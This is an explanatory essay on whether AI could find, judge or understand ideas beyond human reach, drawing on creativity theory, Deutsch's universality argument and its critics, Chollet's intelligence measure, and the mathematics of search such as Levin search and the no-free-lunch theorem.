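# Whether AI could find and compare ideas in ways humans cannot, and what this means for claims of superintelligence

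## What it would mean to find and compare ideas better than humans

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that far outperforms humans at nearly every kind of thinking. Most people who use the word today mean an artificial intelligence (AI). Some believe it would have thoughts that no human could follow even with unlimited time, much as a dog cannot follow algebra. Others believe it would think as humans do, only much faster and with far more memory, in which case people could in principle follow all of its work given enough time. This disagreement is hard to resolve while thinking is treated as a single thing, so it helps to divide thinking into parts first.

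### Producing, judging and keeping ideas

One old view treats thinking as trial and error. Someone produces candidate ideas, judges how good each one is, and keeps only some. These steps are generation, evaluation and selection. Evaluation needs a criterion. A chess player judges a move by whether it helps them win, and a physicist judges a theory by whether it predicts correctly.

The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed this scheme in a 1960 article and called it "blind variation and selective retention". Simonton (2022) points out in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* that Alexander Bain had published much the same idea in 1855, before Darwin's theory of evolution appeared. Campbell's "selective retention" combines evaluation and selection. They are worth separating because a person can judge an idea correctly and still drop it, for example for lack of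 money.

"Blind" does not mean random here. On Simonton's definition, an idea is blind to the extent that its creator does not know, when producing it, how useful it will turn out to be. He puts this into a formula with three quantities, each between 0 and 1: p is the probability that the idea comes to mind straight away, u is its final usefulness, and v is how much the creator knew about that usefulness beforehand. The creativity of the idea is then

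c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v).

Under Simonton's definition, an unlikely idea (p = 0.1) that proves very useful (u = 0.9) and began as an informed hunch (v = 0.5) scores about 0.41. Someone who solves a quadratic equation with the school formula scores zero, because they already knew the formula would work (v = 1). If the definition is sound, every mind, however clever, has to evaluate its ideas, because it isn't discovering anything when it already knows that an idea is good.

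Critics have objected that experts do not search blindly, because their knowledge guides them towards promising ideas. Simonton replies that guidance comes in degrees, so an idea can be partly guided and partly blind. Another worry is that the scheme is true by definition. *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter of Cziko's book *Without Miracles*, considers this worry and also looks for exceptions. A locksmith can make a key without guessing by pushing a blank into the lock and filing it where the lock leaves marks, but this only copies a shape already in the lock. Cziko concludes that Campbell goes too far if he means that every good fit comes from trial and error, and is right if he means that all new knowledge does. That seems fair, but it leaves open how good the guesses are, and a machine might well guess better than a person.

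AI might also compare ideas better. Simonton thinks that people very rarely weigh several ideas at once in their heads, because human working memory is too small. They take ideas one at a time or move the comparison outside the head, as doctors do when they test three treatments in one clinical trial. A machine with a larger working memory would not need to move the comparison outside, but a patient person can still work through it on paper.

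### A model of the search for ideas

Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, gives a more exact version of the scheme. It has four main parts:

- U, the universe, contains every possible idea, finished or half-formed, including an empty one to start from.
- R is the set of rules that define which ideas count as the kind of thing wanted. The ideas that pass make up the "conceptual space".
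- T is the strategy for getting from the ideas in hand to the next ones.
- E is the set of rules for scoring ideas.

R and E each score an idea from 0 to 1, and the idea passes at 0.5 or above. T turns one ordered list of ideas into another and may use R and E to do so. The search starts with a list that holds only the empty idea, applies T repeatedly, and collects every idea that appears in any of the lists. The successes are the collected ideas that pass E. In Campbell's terms, T is generation, E is evaluation, and the 0.5 cut-off is selection. R has no counterpart among his steps because it defines what is being searched for.

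Suppose a chemist wants a better drug for high blood pressure. R limits the candidates to substances that patients can take as a pill. T is the search method, which starts from a known drug, changes one chemical group at a time, and continues only from a substance that improves on the last one. E scores each substance by how far it lowers blood pressure, in millimetres of mercury.

| Substance | How to get to it | Fall in pressure | Harms kidneys | Form |
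|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the known drug | 5 | no | pill |
| B | one change to A | 8 | yes | pill |
| C | one change to B | 4 | no | pill |
| D | one change to C | 20 | no | pill |
| P | a protein, built from scratch | 25 | no | injection |

The chemist moves from A to B, tries C, finds it worse, and stops at B. The chemist never makes D, which is a legitimate candidate and by far the best pill. Wiggins calls this kind of failure "generative uninspiration", where the space contains good ideas but the strategy leads to none of them.

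Suppose T changes so that the chemist will continue after one bad result. The path now runs through C to D. The chemist's idea of what a drug is and what makes one good hasn't changed.

Suppose instead that R changes to allow injections. P is now a valid candidate and has the highest score in the table. But P is a protein, and altering A one group at a time won't produce one, so the chemist still ends up with B until T changes too.

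A change in E, by contrast, can change which substance counts as best even if the chemist makes no new molecules. If the chemist begins to reject anything that harms the kidneys, B drops out and A becomes the best substance made so far. The new criterion also puts D out of reach, because the only route to D goes through B and the chemist will no longer continue from there. Extra speed helps T directly but doesn't add a missing standard to E, so a chemist who had never thought of checking kidneys could make molecules a thousand times faster without ever noticing what was wrong with B.

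### Combining, exploring and transforming

Wiggins built the model to make some of Margaret Boden's ideas precise. Boden was a philosopher and cognitive scientist who studied creativity in people and computers. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), she defines creativity as the ability to generate new and valuable ideas. She distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A theorem rediscovered by a schoolchild is new to the child but not new in history. Boden then describes three ways of arriving at new ideas.

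Combining joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. In Wiggins's terms, it is one way of running T, which can draw on several ideas in the list at once. Exploring means seeing what an accepted style of thinking contains, so T runs while R stays fixed. Boden thinks professional artists and scientists spend the vast majority of their time exploring. Transforming changes the style itself, and so changes R. Boden's favourite example is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out a ring structure for benzene. Kekulé dropped that assumption and opened up a whole branch of chemistry.

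Wiggins allows for T changing while R stays the same, which Boden's scheme does not. An expert organist and a struggling student may follow the same rules for harmonising a tune in the style of Bach but use entirely different techniques. He also doubts that transforming the rules is always a greater achievement than working within them. One thinker might change the rules just enough to admit one dull idea, while another finds something extraordinary that the old rules already allowed.

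Wiggins and Boden disagree about how fundamental the difference between exploring and transforming is. Wiggins argues that sets of rules can themselves be searched, so transforming is exploring at a higher level. Boden answers that exploring leaves the rules alone while transforming alters some of them, though she concedes that the line is blurred because any tweak to a rule allows something new. If Wiggins is right, a program can have revolutionary ideas without a special faculty if it has a way to generate and judge sets of rules and, he adds, some awareness of the rules it is already following.

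In the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), Boden describes the deepest creativity as thinking something that one's existing conceptual spaces had made impossible to think. Kekulé's benzene ring was unthinkable in this sense, but students now learn it at school. So an idea isn't beyond human understanding just because nobody at present could think of it. Chemists also needed no new criterion to judge the ring. As Wiggins observes, they valued it for explaining the chemical data, which is what they had wanted from the earlier chain structures.

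Boden also wrote that a computer can produce new combinations endlessly, but that it is hard to produce and prune them so that many are worth having. Programs in 2009, she said, lacked the rich store of knowledge about the world that people use for this.

### What people mean by superintelligence

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and does best on tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks "that humans just can't in practice", according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter. It need not be better or faster at the things humans already do. The summary compares the three forms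 to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better cakes.

Bostrom explains quality superintelligence by comparing humans with other animals, which suggests a mind with thoughts humans could not understand. But the phrase "in practice" requires less. A machine that finds substance D when every chemist stops at B has also done something humans do not do in practice, even though any of those chemists could understand D within minutes. Bostrom also thinks the three forms of superintelligence converge in the end, because each could build the others.

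*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a more recent report from the AI company Google DeepMind, sets aside the question of kind and defines its terms by performance. It defines "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. The definition of ASI excludes programs that excel in a single field, such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go.

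They also propose a benchmark: an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it should take perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The benchmark specifies 2010 technology because experts with current or future technology might first build an ASI and then have it solve the problem.

A system could probably pass much of this test on speed alone. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes a passage about a human brain copied into software. At ten thousand times normal speed, the copy would write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day, so it would take about a hundred working days to match the 100,000 years of work that ten thousand experts do in a decade. It would do this while thinking only human thoughts.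 This calculation ignores the variety of views in a large group. It also ignores the fact, which Genewein and colleagues stress, that many experiments take the same time however fast the experimenter thinks.

The advantages of digital minds that Genewein and colleagues list are also mostly differences of degree: faster input and output, faster processing, larger memory, perfect copying, and the sharing of experience between copies. Today's systems can already memorise large parts of the internet, which supplies much of the knowledge that Boden found missing. The report does raise one possible difference in kind, citing an argument by N. Lawrence that humans form deep, simplified models of the world because so little information can pass in and out of a human head. Machines have no such bottleneck, so they might never form those abstractions, or might form very different ones. The report notes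 that training on human data seems to give models at least some grasp of human abstractions, but it leaves the question open.

### Three claims that people run together

"AI will have ideas that humans cannot have" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may be worth nothing for another.

Finding and comparing ideas better than humans can mean understanding ideas outside human reach. A mind's reach is the set of ideas it could understand given unlimited time and memory. In Wiggins's terms, some of U would stay closed to people whatever R and T they adopted. The physicist David Deutsch argues that there are no such ideas. Impressive discoveries can hardly settle this, because a proof too long to read in a lifetime may only require more time, and an idea that baffles everyone today may be understood later, as the benzene ring was. To claim that an AI could understand ideas outside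 human reach, one needs an argument about what minds of a given make-up can represent at all, and that argument has to come mostly from philosophy and the theory of computation.

Finding ideas better than humans can mean that an AI finds ideas humans could understand but would not find. This is a claim about T, and discoveries count as evidence for it. How strongly a discovery supports the claim depends on how hard and how long people had looked, whether they understood the idea once they saw it, and whether the machine had a better strategy or just made more attempts. The claim also needs a time limit, because it is much easier to support the claim that humans would not find an idea in ten years than the claim that they would never find it.

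It can also mean that an AI might judge ideas by criteria that humans lack, which is a claim about E. AlphaGo doesn't meet this standard, because although it judged positions better than the champions it beat, it judged them by the prospect of winning, as the champions did. Good evidence would be a system whose verdicts kept proving right when experts disagreed with them after carefully applying every standard they had. But people can only confirm that a verdict is right by a test they already accept, and that test was arguably their criterion all along. The chemist's kidney check has the same problem, because it was new to the chemist but served a concern for the patient's health that had been there from the start.

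## The argument that humans can already understand anything

David Deutsch, who helped found quantum computing, argues in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that humans can understand any idea. His conclusion depends on both a strongly supported claim about what brains can compute and a conjecture about what minds can explain.

### What it means for a brain to be universal

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a table of rules. Three rules are enough to add one to a binary number. The machine starts at the rightmost digit. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves one place left. If it reads a 0, it writes 1 and stops. If it reads a blank, it does the same. Given 1011 (eleven), it produces 1100 (twelve).

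Each table defines a different machine, but Turing showed that a single machine can do the work of all the others if someone writes their tables on its tape. This ability to run any program, given enough time and memory, is called computational universality. Ordinary laptops have it, except that their memory is finite. A person with a pencil and enough paper has it too, because anyone who can look up a rule and copy a symbol can carry out any program by hand.

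Turing was writing about calculation, but a brain is a physical object and might do things that no calculation can reproduce. In *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), a podcast hosted by the investor Naval Ravikant with the writer Brett Hall, Deutsch says he has proved that if quantum theory is true, Turing's idea also holds for physics. A universal computer could then perform any computation that any physical object can perform.

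### Deutsch's argument step by step

Deutsch set out most of the reasoning in *David Deutsch*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Together with the book, it goes like this:

1. A brain is a physical object, so a universal computer could do whatever a brain does. The same is true of an alien's brain or an AI's hardware.
2. Human brains are universal too, so with enough time and memory they can run any program that those other minds run.
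3. The hardware of one mind can therefore limit it, compared with another, only in speed and memory.
4. People can extend both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
5. Human software can create and understand any explanation that any mind could understand. Deutsch calls a mind with this ability a universal explainer.
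6. So no AI or alien could understand anything that is closed to humans.

Step 5 doesn't follow from the first four steps, which are about computation. A laptop can run a program that plays chess better than any human and another that adds up a shopping bill, but the laptop's universality doesn't make the shopping program good at chess. Similarly, the brain's universality doesn't show that the program now running on it can explain everything.

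Deutsch partly accepts this. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he tells the psychologist Steven Pinker that a universal machine comes with almost nothing built in, and that the hard part is creating the knowledge to program it. But he also says that the most a program could be is an AGI, because no program can exceed the abilities of a universal Turing machine. That limits what programs can compute, but the chess program and the shopping program are both within that limit, and the chess program is still far better at chess.

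Deutsch also acknowledges that he has no proof. After a journalist credited him with the view that the philosopher Karl Popper proved AI could not be superintelligent, he told Naval that he had never said this, and that proving anything about AGI is "inherently impossible if we don't have a theory of AGI". Digital Trends' *The father of quantum computing believes AGI will be a person* (2025) quotes him as saying that AGI is the one kind of program nobody understands even in principle, and that the first sign of it would be a published theory rather than a machine. He thinks the human mind is also a program of this kind. If nobody has a theory of such programs, nobody can yet prove what the human mind can or cannot explain.

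### Why Deutsch thinks explanation has no limit

Deutsch thinks all knowledge is conjecture, so the lack of a proof wouldn't trouble him much. His main reason for step 5 is that the alternative explains nothing. If people could not understand some part of the world even with unlimited computing power, that part might as well be magic. In the book he compares a realm that only superhumans can explain to the realm of the Greek gods, and thinks that anyone who accepts such a realm had no good reason to give up the gods. He told Patel that anyone who claims something is impossible needs to explain why. Otherwise one could just as well claim that a robot reciting a prepared script had replaced Patel a minute earlier.

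The demand for an explanation is reasonable, but it also applies to anyone who says that humans can understand everything. And an idea can be impossible for some minds to understand without being supernatural, as quantum theory is for chimpanzees.

Deutsch answers that animals don't explain anything. A wolf can dodge trees it has never seen because its genes hold a sophisticated program for dodging trees, but it can't tell a story about the chase. Humans can explain, and he suspects that this ability is all or nothing. One reason he gives, in the Walker dialogue, is that nobody can say in advance what knowledge a problem will need. In 1900 nobody would have guessed that uranium atoms could be used to generate vast amounts of electricity, so a machine built then that was incapable of thinking about uranium would eventually have gotten stuck. Humans had no such restriction and didn't get stuck.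 But this shows only that a limited mind eventually meets a problem it can't solve. Humans may not have met theirs yet, since modern science is only a few centuries old.

Deutsch also argues that people can move from one idea to another without going through every step in between. Evolution improves an organism by small steps, and each step has to leave it alive. An engineer can propose a new kind of tailplane in one sentence, without building intermediate aeroplanes that would crash. Deutsch told Naval that universality means people can reach any idea and criticise it. A chemist who understood how a blood-pressure drug works might likewise go straight to the best version without making the bad ones first. Explanation therefore makes people much better at generating ideas, but their ability to skip some intermediate steps doesn't show that they can always do so.

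The astrophysicist Martin Rees thinks aliens might have brains adapted to concepts that humans lack, and that extra speed or memory could not make up for the difference. Deutsch replied in the Patel interview that a special region of the brain only exchanges electrical and chemical signals with the regions around it. An artificial device could compute the same signals, he said, so a person who lacked the region could have the device fitted instead.

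But this argument also applies to apes. Deutsch told Patel that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could probably give it a fully human intellect. If a mind's reach includes whatever it could understand after any alteration, apes already have the same reach as humans, and the claim is no longer interesting. If reach includes only what a mind could understand with more time and memory, the device adds more than that, and Rees could be right.

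### People who never learn

Many people never understand quantum computing, and Patel doubted that all of them could. He cited an American literacy survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of adults scored at the lowest level, which meant they couldn't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch replied that so many people could not all have defective brain hardware. He said the difference had to lie in what they had learned and what they wanted to learn. He compared them to Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he doesn't want it enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate, and they quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak.

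Patel then pointed out that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8, roughly as closely as one person's scores on different days. Genes that shape the brain's hardware would easily explain this. Deutsch suggested that parents might be unknowingly responding to some inherited trait that researchers have not measured. Patel found it odd that researchers would have missed a trait that parents respond to so reliably.

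Pinker made a more careful case in the Walker dialogue. Heritability measures how much of the variation between people in a particular group is accounted for by genetic differences. It is well above zero for nearly every measurable psychological trait, and Pinker doesn't think one can dismiss that. He agreed, though, that genes can act indirectly, for example through a person's looks, or by inclining clever children to spend more time in libraries.

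These findings are stronger evidence against Deutsch's account of why people differ than against universality. A slow learner and a fast learner could eventually understand the same things, and an inherited difference in speed would produce much the same test scores as an inherited difference in what people can understand. A harder problem for Deutsch is that if the ability to explain is all or nothing, there should be a sharp boundary between people who could come to understand anything and people who couldn't, and nobody has found one. Deutsch puts people with severe brain damage below the boundary and everyone else above it. Whenever someone above it fails to understand something, Deutsch can blame a lack of time, background or desire.

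This makes his view very hard to test. He told Patel that "all interesting problems are soluble" is a philosophical theory that no experiment could prove wrong. But if the view is compatible with every possible failure, people's successes can't give it much support.

### Following a program is not understanding it

A child could apply the three rules for adding one without knowing that the marks stand for numbers. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle based an argument on a similar case. He imagined a man in a room who answers written questions in Chinese by following a rule book. The answers convince Chinese speakers outside that he understands the language, but he doesn't. Likewise, a person might run an AI's program on paper for a million years, write down the theory of physics it produces, and not understand the theory.

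Deutsch's defenders reply that he never equated running a program with understanding it. He needs a separate idea, the universal explainer, because running programs isn't enough. That clears him of confusion, but if the two are different, the fact that humans can run every program is no reason to think they can understand every explanation. Step 5 then needs a separate argument.

Other critics object that nothing real is universal, because no physical machine has infinite memory. However many notebooks a person uses, some programs will be too large to fit in them and the person's brain. Deutsch grants this. He told Walker that his own computer has finite memory and will eventually break down, but that it behaves exactly like a universal machine as long as nobody runs into those limits. When people do run into them, they can add more memory. An AI's memory is also finite, so the objection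 applies to AIs as well as humans.

But understanding may depend on whether the memory is inside the brain. Someone who writes out an argument over ten thousand pages can check every page and still never hold enough of it in mind to see why it works. Patel doubted that anyone could easily expand the brain itself. People partly compensate by packing many details into one concept, as when a mathematician uses a whole theorem as a single step in the next proof. This helps a great deal when the material has a structure to exploit, but step 5 depends partly on the assumption that it always helps.

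### Whether anything lies above universality

Some people who write about AI online reach Deutsch's conclusion by comparing kinds of machine. A machine with a fixed number of internal states and nowhere to write can't check whether every opening bracket in a formula has a closing one, because with enough brackets it runs out of states to count them. A Turing machine can write down its count, so it can check a formula of any length. Nobody knows how to build a machine that can compute something a Turing machine can't. These writers argue that minds are similar. In their view, evolution produced a mind that can learn anything learnable somewhere between honeybees and humans. No mind could learn more than that, so a superintelligence would only be faster and have more memory.

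An ant's brain may be universal too, however. It has roughly a quarter of a million neurons, enough parts for a simple computer, yet ants don't understand physics. The usual reply, which seems right, is that nobody can teach an ant to follow an arbitrary program, whereas people can learn to do so and even invented the idea. But that means the software is what matters, and there the comparison with Turing machines fails, because Turing had an exact definition and a proof, while nobody has a comparable proof for a "universal learner", or even an agreed definition.

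There could be further leaps to universality beyond the human one, since a system can be universal for one kind of thing and still leave out others. Deutsch illustrates such a leap with numerals. Some ancient systems could only write numbers up to a certain size, while the ten digits can express any whole number, though on their own they can't express one half.

### Eight ways of handling constraints

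Another argument starts from a definition of intelligence as the ability to make sense of things under constraints, such as missing information, scarce resources or conflicting demands. Its proponent classifies the constraints and the possible responses to them, such as reallocating resources or reinterpreting information, and arrives at exactly eight modes of intelligence. On this view, extra computing power makes a mind better at these modes but can't add another.

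The list may be incomplete. The proponent replies that anyone who believes in a ninth mode should describe it, since the mere possibility of something inconceivable is a poor argument. This is partly fair, but a mind that lacked a ninth mode might well find it inconceivable. A more serious problem is that even a complete list wouldn't show how much a mind using these modes can understand. If any system that copes with missing information uses them, then chimpanzees do too, and the list doesn't explain why chimpanzees can't learn quantum theory.

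The argument also includes a test, by which a machine's output isn't intelligent if the machine can't explain it to a human, even in principle and with plenty of time. In the same way, a mathematician whose proof nobody could ever follow has failed to communicate a proof. But people can confirm results they can't follow. A proof checker such as Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formally written proof, can confirm a proof that no human has read, and a drug can cure patients even when no one knows why it works.

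Physics would also fail this kind of test if the audience were chimpanzees. Anyone who replies that chimpanzees don't count because, unlike humans, they aren't general thinkers is assuming that humans have passed the last threshold, which is the point in dispute.

### Intelligence as a ratio

François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, argues that intelligence has a different sort of limit. In a post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he calls it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", rather than something that can grow forever, like height. He compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, where further improvement becomes marginal once the ball is nearly spherical.

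The idea goes back to a measure of intelligence that Chollet proposed in 2019. As pgpbpadilla's *chollet general intelligence test* explains, the measure compares how far a system has to generalise with how much it already knew. In simplified form,

intelligence = difficulty of generalising ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience).

Suppose two systems master the same task, which has a difficulty of 6. Both start with 2 units of built-in knowledge, but one needs 1 unit of experience and the other needs 10. The first scores 6 ÷ 3 = 2 and the second scores 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5, although they perform equally well. The ratio has a ceiling because no learner can learn more from its experience than the experience supports.

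Towell agrees that intelligence is not a single quantity like height, but thinks Chollet's view is otherwise mostly wrong. Even if a ceiling exists, the comparison with a ball doesn't show how close humans are to it. Small improvements near a ceiling can also matter a lot. Someone who gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete a hundred independent steps without a mistake only about 0.6 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, the figure is about 90 per cent.

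The ratio also does not measure how much a mind ends up knowing. An inefficient learner with vast experience may know far more than an efficient one with very little, so a limit on efficiency does not restrict which ideas a mind can have.

Some commentators think recent events point to diminishing returns from intelligence. In Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, the economics writer Noah Smith observed in July 2026 that AI had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra, but daily life had hardly changed. He reports one explanation on which extra intelligence achieves less and less, and another on which poor governance and other frictions delay its benefits. Slow economic change fits both explanations, so it is weak evidence for Chollet's ceiling, and it has no bearing on whether some ideas are beyond human understanding.

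### The case for cognitive closure

Cognitive closure means that a mind's make-up prevents it from ever grasping certain ideas. Rees argues that just as chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, human brains may be unable to take in some aspects of reality. The science journalist John Horgan defends him in the Scientific American article *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* Horgan points out that people evolved to reproduce, not to understand black holes. He thinks physicists already struggle to understand quantum mechanics, because they accept it for its accurate predictions and not because it makes sense to them.

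Neither point settles much. People didn't evolve to do calculus either, and many of them learn it. Deutsch thinks quantum mechanics makes perfect sense on the many-worlds interpretation, in which a particle follows every path open to it, each in a different universe. Horgan replies that very few other physicists find this compelling. But physicists who reject many worlds generally understand what it claims, so their disagreement about which explanation is true doesn't show that they are unable to understand one.

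The linguist Noam Chomsky argues that the way human minds are built limits what people can understand. Children learn to speak quickly from limited evidence, which suggests to him that they start with a great deal of mental structure. He expects this structure to make some things easy to learn and put others out of reach. Rats can learn many mazes, but they can't learn one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered junction. Chomsky separates problems, which people can hope to solve, from mysteries, which they can't. A species with a different mind might find some human mysteries simple.

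In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued more generally that if a mind's built-in structure limits the concepts it can form, there will be thoughts it can't think. This applies to every kind of mind, including an AI. How much it limits a mind depends on whether that mind can build new concepts out of old ones. If it can, a few starting concepts might be enough, as 0 and 1 are enough to write any program. Fodor would have found this less reassuring, because he thought that most everyday concepts are not built from simpler ones.

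Colin McGinn, another philosopher, has the most specific argument. He thinks that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that humans will never understand it. People can learn about consciousness by introspection, but introspection doesn't reveal the brain. They can observe the brain with their senses and instruments, but they never observe consciousness there. They can also infer hidden causes from what they observe, but McGinn thinks this won't help, because explaining physical observations of the brain only ever requires more physical causes.

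McGinn at least meets Deutsch's demand, since he explains why understanding consciousness should be impossible. But the last step of his argument is weak, because scientists don't have to explain brain scans in isolation. They can look for a theory that covers both the scans and what people report about their experience. Physics has also often needed concepts that resemble nothing anyone has perceived, such as curved spacetime. McGinn could answer that curved spacetime still explains things people can perceive. His argument gives a reason to expect that consciousness will be difficult to understand, but not much reason to think that the difficulty is permanent.

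Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *A conversation with Claude* (2026) that human science reduces nature to formulas short enough to pass from person to person, and that some useful patterns may be too complex for that. An AI might find and use these patterns but probably couldn't explain them to people, any more than people can explain quantum mechanics to a dog.

The News' *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that Logan Wright of Yale thinks an AI will soon design an experiment that humans can't comprehend. 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026) reports that Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen predicts solutions in physics that physicists no longer understand. But Krenn thinks software tools, perhaps neural networks themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

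If Krenn is right about the tools, these solutions are not closed to humans. Smith's patterns also seem to be beyond humans only because of their size. No mind can have a short explanation of a pattern that has no summary shorter than itself, and an AI would only have more room to store it. If a pattern does have a shorter summary, but one that runs to a million pages, people lack only the time and memory to take it in. To show closure, Smith would need a pattern that an AI could understand but a human with unlimited time and memory could not.

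### Whether anyone could recognise a closed idea

Humans can tell that rats can't understand prime numbers because humans know what prime numbers are. No human can identify an idea beyond human understanding in the same way, but an AI might. Suppose an AI had a theory of physics whose predictions kept coming true, and it spent a century trying and failing to teach the theory to the best physicists. That would be impressive, but it wouldn't prove that humans are incapable of understanding the theory. The theory might be very long, the AI might be a poor teacher, or the physicists might have needed another century.

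People would learn more from a successful lesson. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch about a future GPT-8 that solves quantum gravity and can explain why it chose the problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. If people followed the explanation, they would also know that they can understand quantum gravity, though not whether they can understand the next theory. But failing to understand an idea doesn't show that people never could.

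A proof could show that some ideas are beyond human understanding, even though observation can't. Computer scientists can prove that a machine with a fixed number of states will fail to match brackets, because they know exactly how the machine works. A person could accept a similar proof about human minds without understanding the ideas it ruled out. But such a proof would require a theory of how people form explanations, and Deutsch would need the same theory to prove that people can form every explanation.

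### Understanding an idea and finding it

The computational half of Deutsch's argument holds despite these objections. No AI could compute anything that people with the same computers couldn't. Humans may be able to understand every explanation, and nobody has produced a clear counterexample, but neither Deutsch nor anyone else has shown that they can.

Even if the argument is true, it covers only what people can understand. They might be able to follow everything an AI discovered and still never have found it themselves. Deutsch told Patel that many problems of finding the shortest route between cities would take people longer than the age of the universe to solve, although the method is simple.

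Deutsch also thinks that theoretical physics began to stagnate in the 1920s, and that otherwise people might have invented quantum computers in the 1930s. He published his design for a universal quantum computer in 1985. If he is right, physicists could have understood the idea for about fifty years before anyone thought of it.

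## What the mathematics of search says about finding ideas

If physicists could have understood quantum computers fifty years before anyone designed one, they lacked a way to find the idea sooner. Mathematicians know a lot about what makes a search slow, and much of it applies to any searcher, human or machine.

### A search that finds everything eventually

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a method that solves any problem for which some program can find an answer and a computer can check it. The method needs no knowledge of the problem. It runs every possible program, but gives more time to short ones. A program's length is its number of bits, or 0s and 1s, and no complete program may be the beginning of a longer one, so that the shares of time never add up to more than the whole. The search goes like this:

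1. In round k, take every program of at most k bits.
2. Run each one for 2^(k − l) steps, where l is its length. In round 10, a 10-bit program gets one step, a 9-bit program gets two, and a 3-bit program gets 128.
3. Check whatever each program prints, and stop if it is a correct answer.
4. Otherwise start round k + 1, in which every program gets twice as long.

Each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time, so a 20-bit program gets about a millionth of it. If that program needs 500 steps to find the answer and have it checked, the whole search ends within about a billion steps, which takes a laptop a few seconds. In general,

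search time ≤ c × 2^l × t,

where l is the length of any program that finds an answer, t is the time it takes, and c is a small constant.

The factor 2^l grows very quickly. A 100-bit program is about as long as a twelve-letter word, but a supercomputer that runs a billion billion steps a second might need tens of thousands of years to reach the program's first step.

It is easy to build a program that finds every checkable answer eventually. A patient person could run Levin's search by hand, so an AI can't find any checkable answer that humans could never find given enough time. The interesting claims are about what each can find in a given time. Hutter (2012) points out in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that a library of every possible book contains no information. A reader still has to work out which book to open, and a good searcher differs from a bad one mainly in the order in which it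 tries things.

Levin's search involves no understanding of what it finds, so it can't settle whether some ideas are beyond humans. It also requires an automatic way to check each candidate solution. Proof checkers provide this in mathematics, but testing a drug usually means giving it to patients and waiting for the results.

### What twenty bits are worth

A search prior is the built-in or learned preference that determines which candidates a searcher tries first. For example, Levin's search favors short programs, and a chemist favors molecules that resemble known drugs. One can think of a prior as a language in which some ideas have short descriptions, as when a mathematician uses one word for a structure that would take a beginner a page to define.

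If a better prior shortens the description of the answer by 20 bits, the search finishes 2^20, or about a million, times faster. A computer a million times faster would finish just as soon with the old prior. Someone who saw only the results couldn't tell whether the prior or the computer had improved, so the distinction between thinking faster and thinking better is less sharp than it seems.

Estimates of AI progress already combine better methods and more hardware in a single figure. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year, which would add up to a million-fold increase, or 20 bits, in six years. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from more spending and 3-fold from more efficient algorithms, so they count better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. Hardware improvements alone would take about 34 years to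 produce the same million-fold increase.

Hutter devised AIXI, an idealised agent that favours short programs. He also distinguishes a speed explosion, in which computing resources grow very rapidly, from an intelligence explosion. He argues that whether anyone would also notice an intelligence explosion depends on what gets faster. If a simulated society and everything around it sped up equally, its members might notice nothing.

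However, speed can make up for a worse prior only when the gap is small. A prior that saves 200 bits speeds up the search by a factor of about 10^60. The supercomputer above would have completed only about 4 × 10^35 steps if it had been running since the Big Bang. A machine whose prior was 200 bits better than ours would find things that no sped-up human could find in practice, even though a human might understand them at once. Whether any AI's prior beats the human one by 5 bits or 200 on a given kind of problem is an empirical question. Likewise, a prior that makes the answer 20 bits longer makes the search about a million times slower.

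### No order of search is best for everything

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved what they called the no-free-lunch theorem. It concerns searchers that test one candidate after another and never test the same one twice. Averaged over all possible problems, every such searcher does equally well. In symbols,

Σ P(y | f, a) = Σ P(y | f, b),

where a and b are any two search methods, y is the list of scores seen after some number of tests, and the sum runs over every possible problem f.

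Suppose, for example, that a chemist has three substances and each one either works or doesn't, which makes eight possible problems. Whichever substance the chemist tests first works in four of the eight. Whatever the result, the next one works in half of the problems consistent with that result. Two tests therefore find at least one working substance in six of the eight problems, and no rule for choosing the tests can improve on that.

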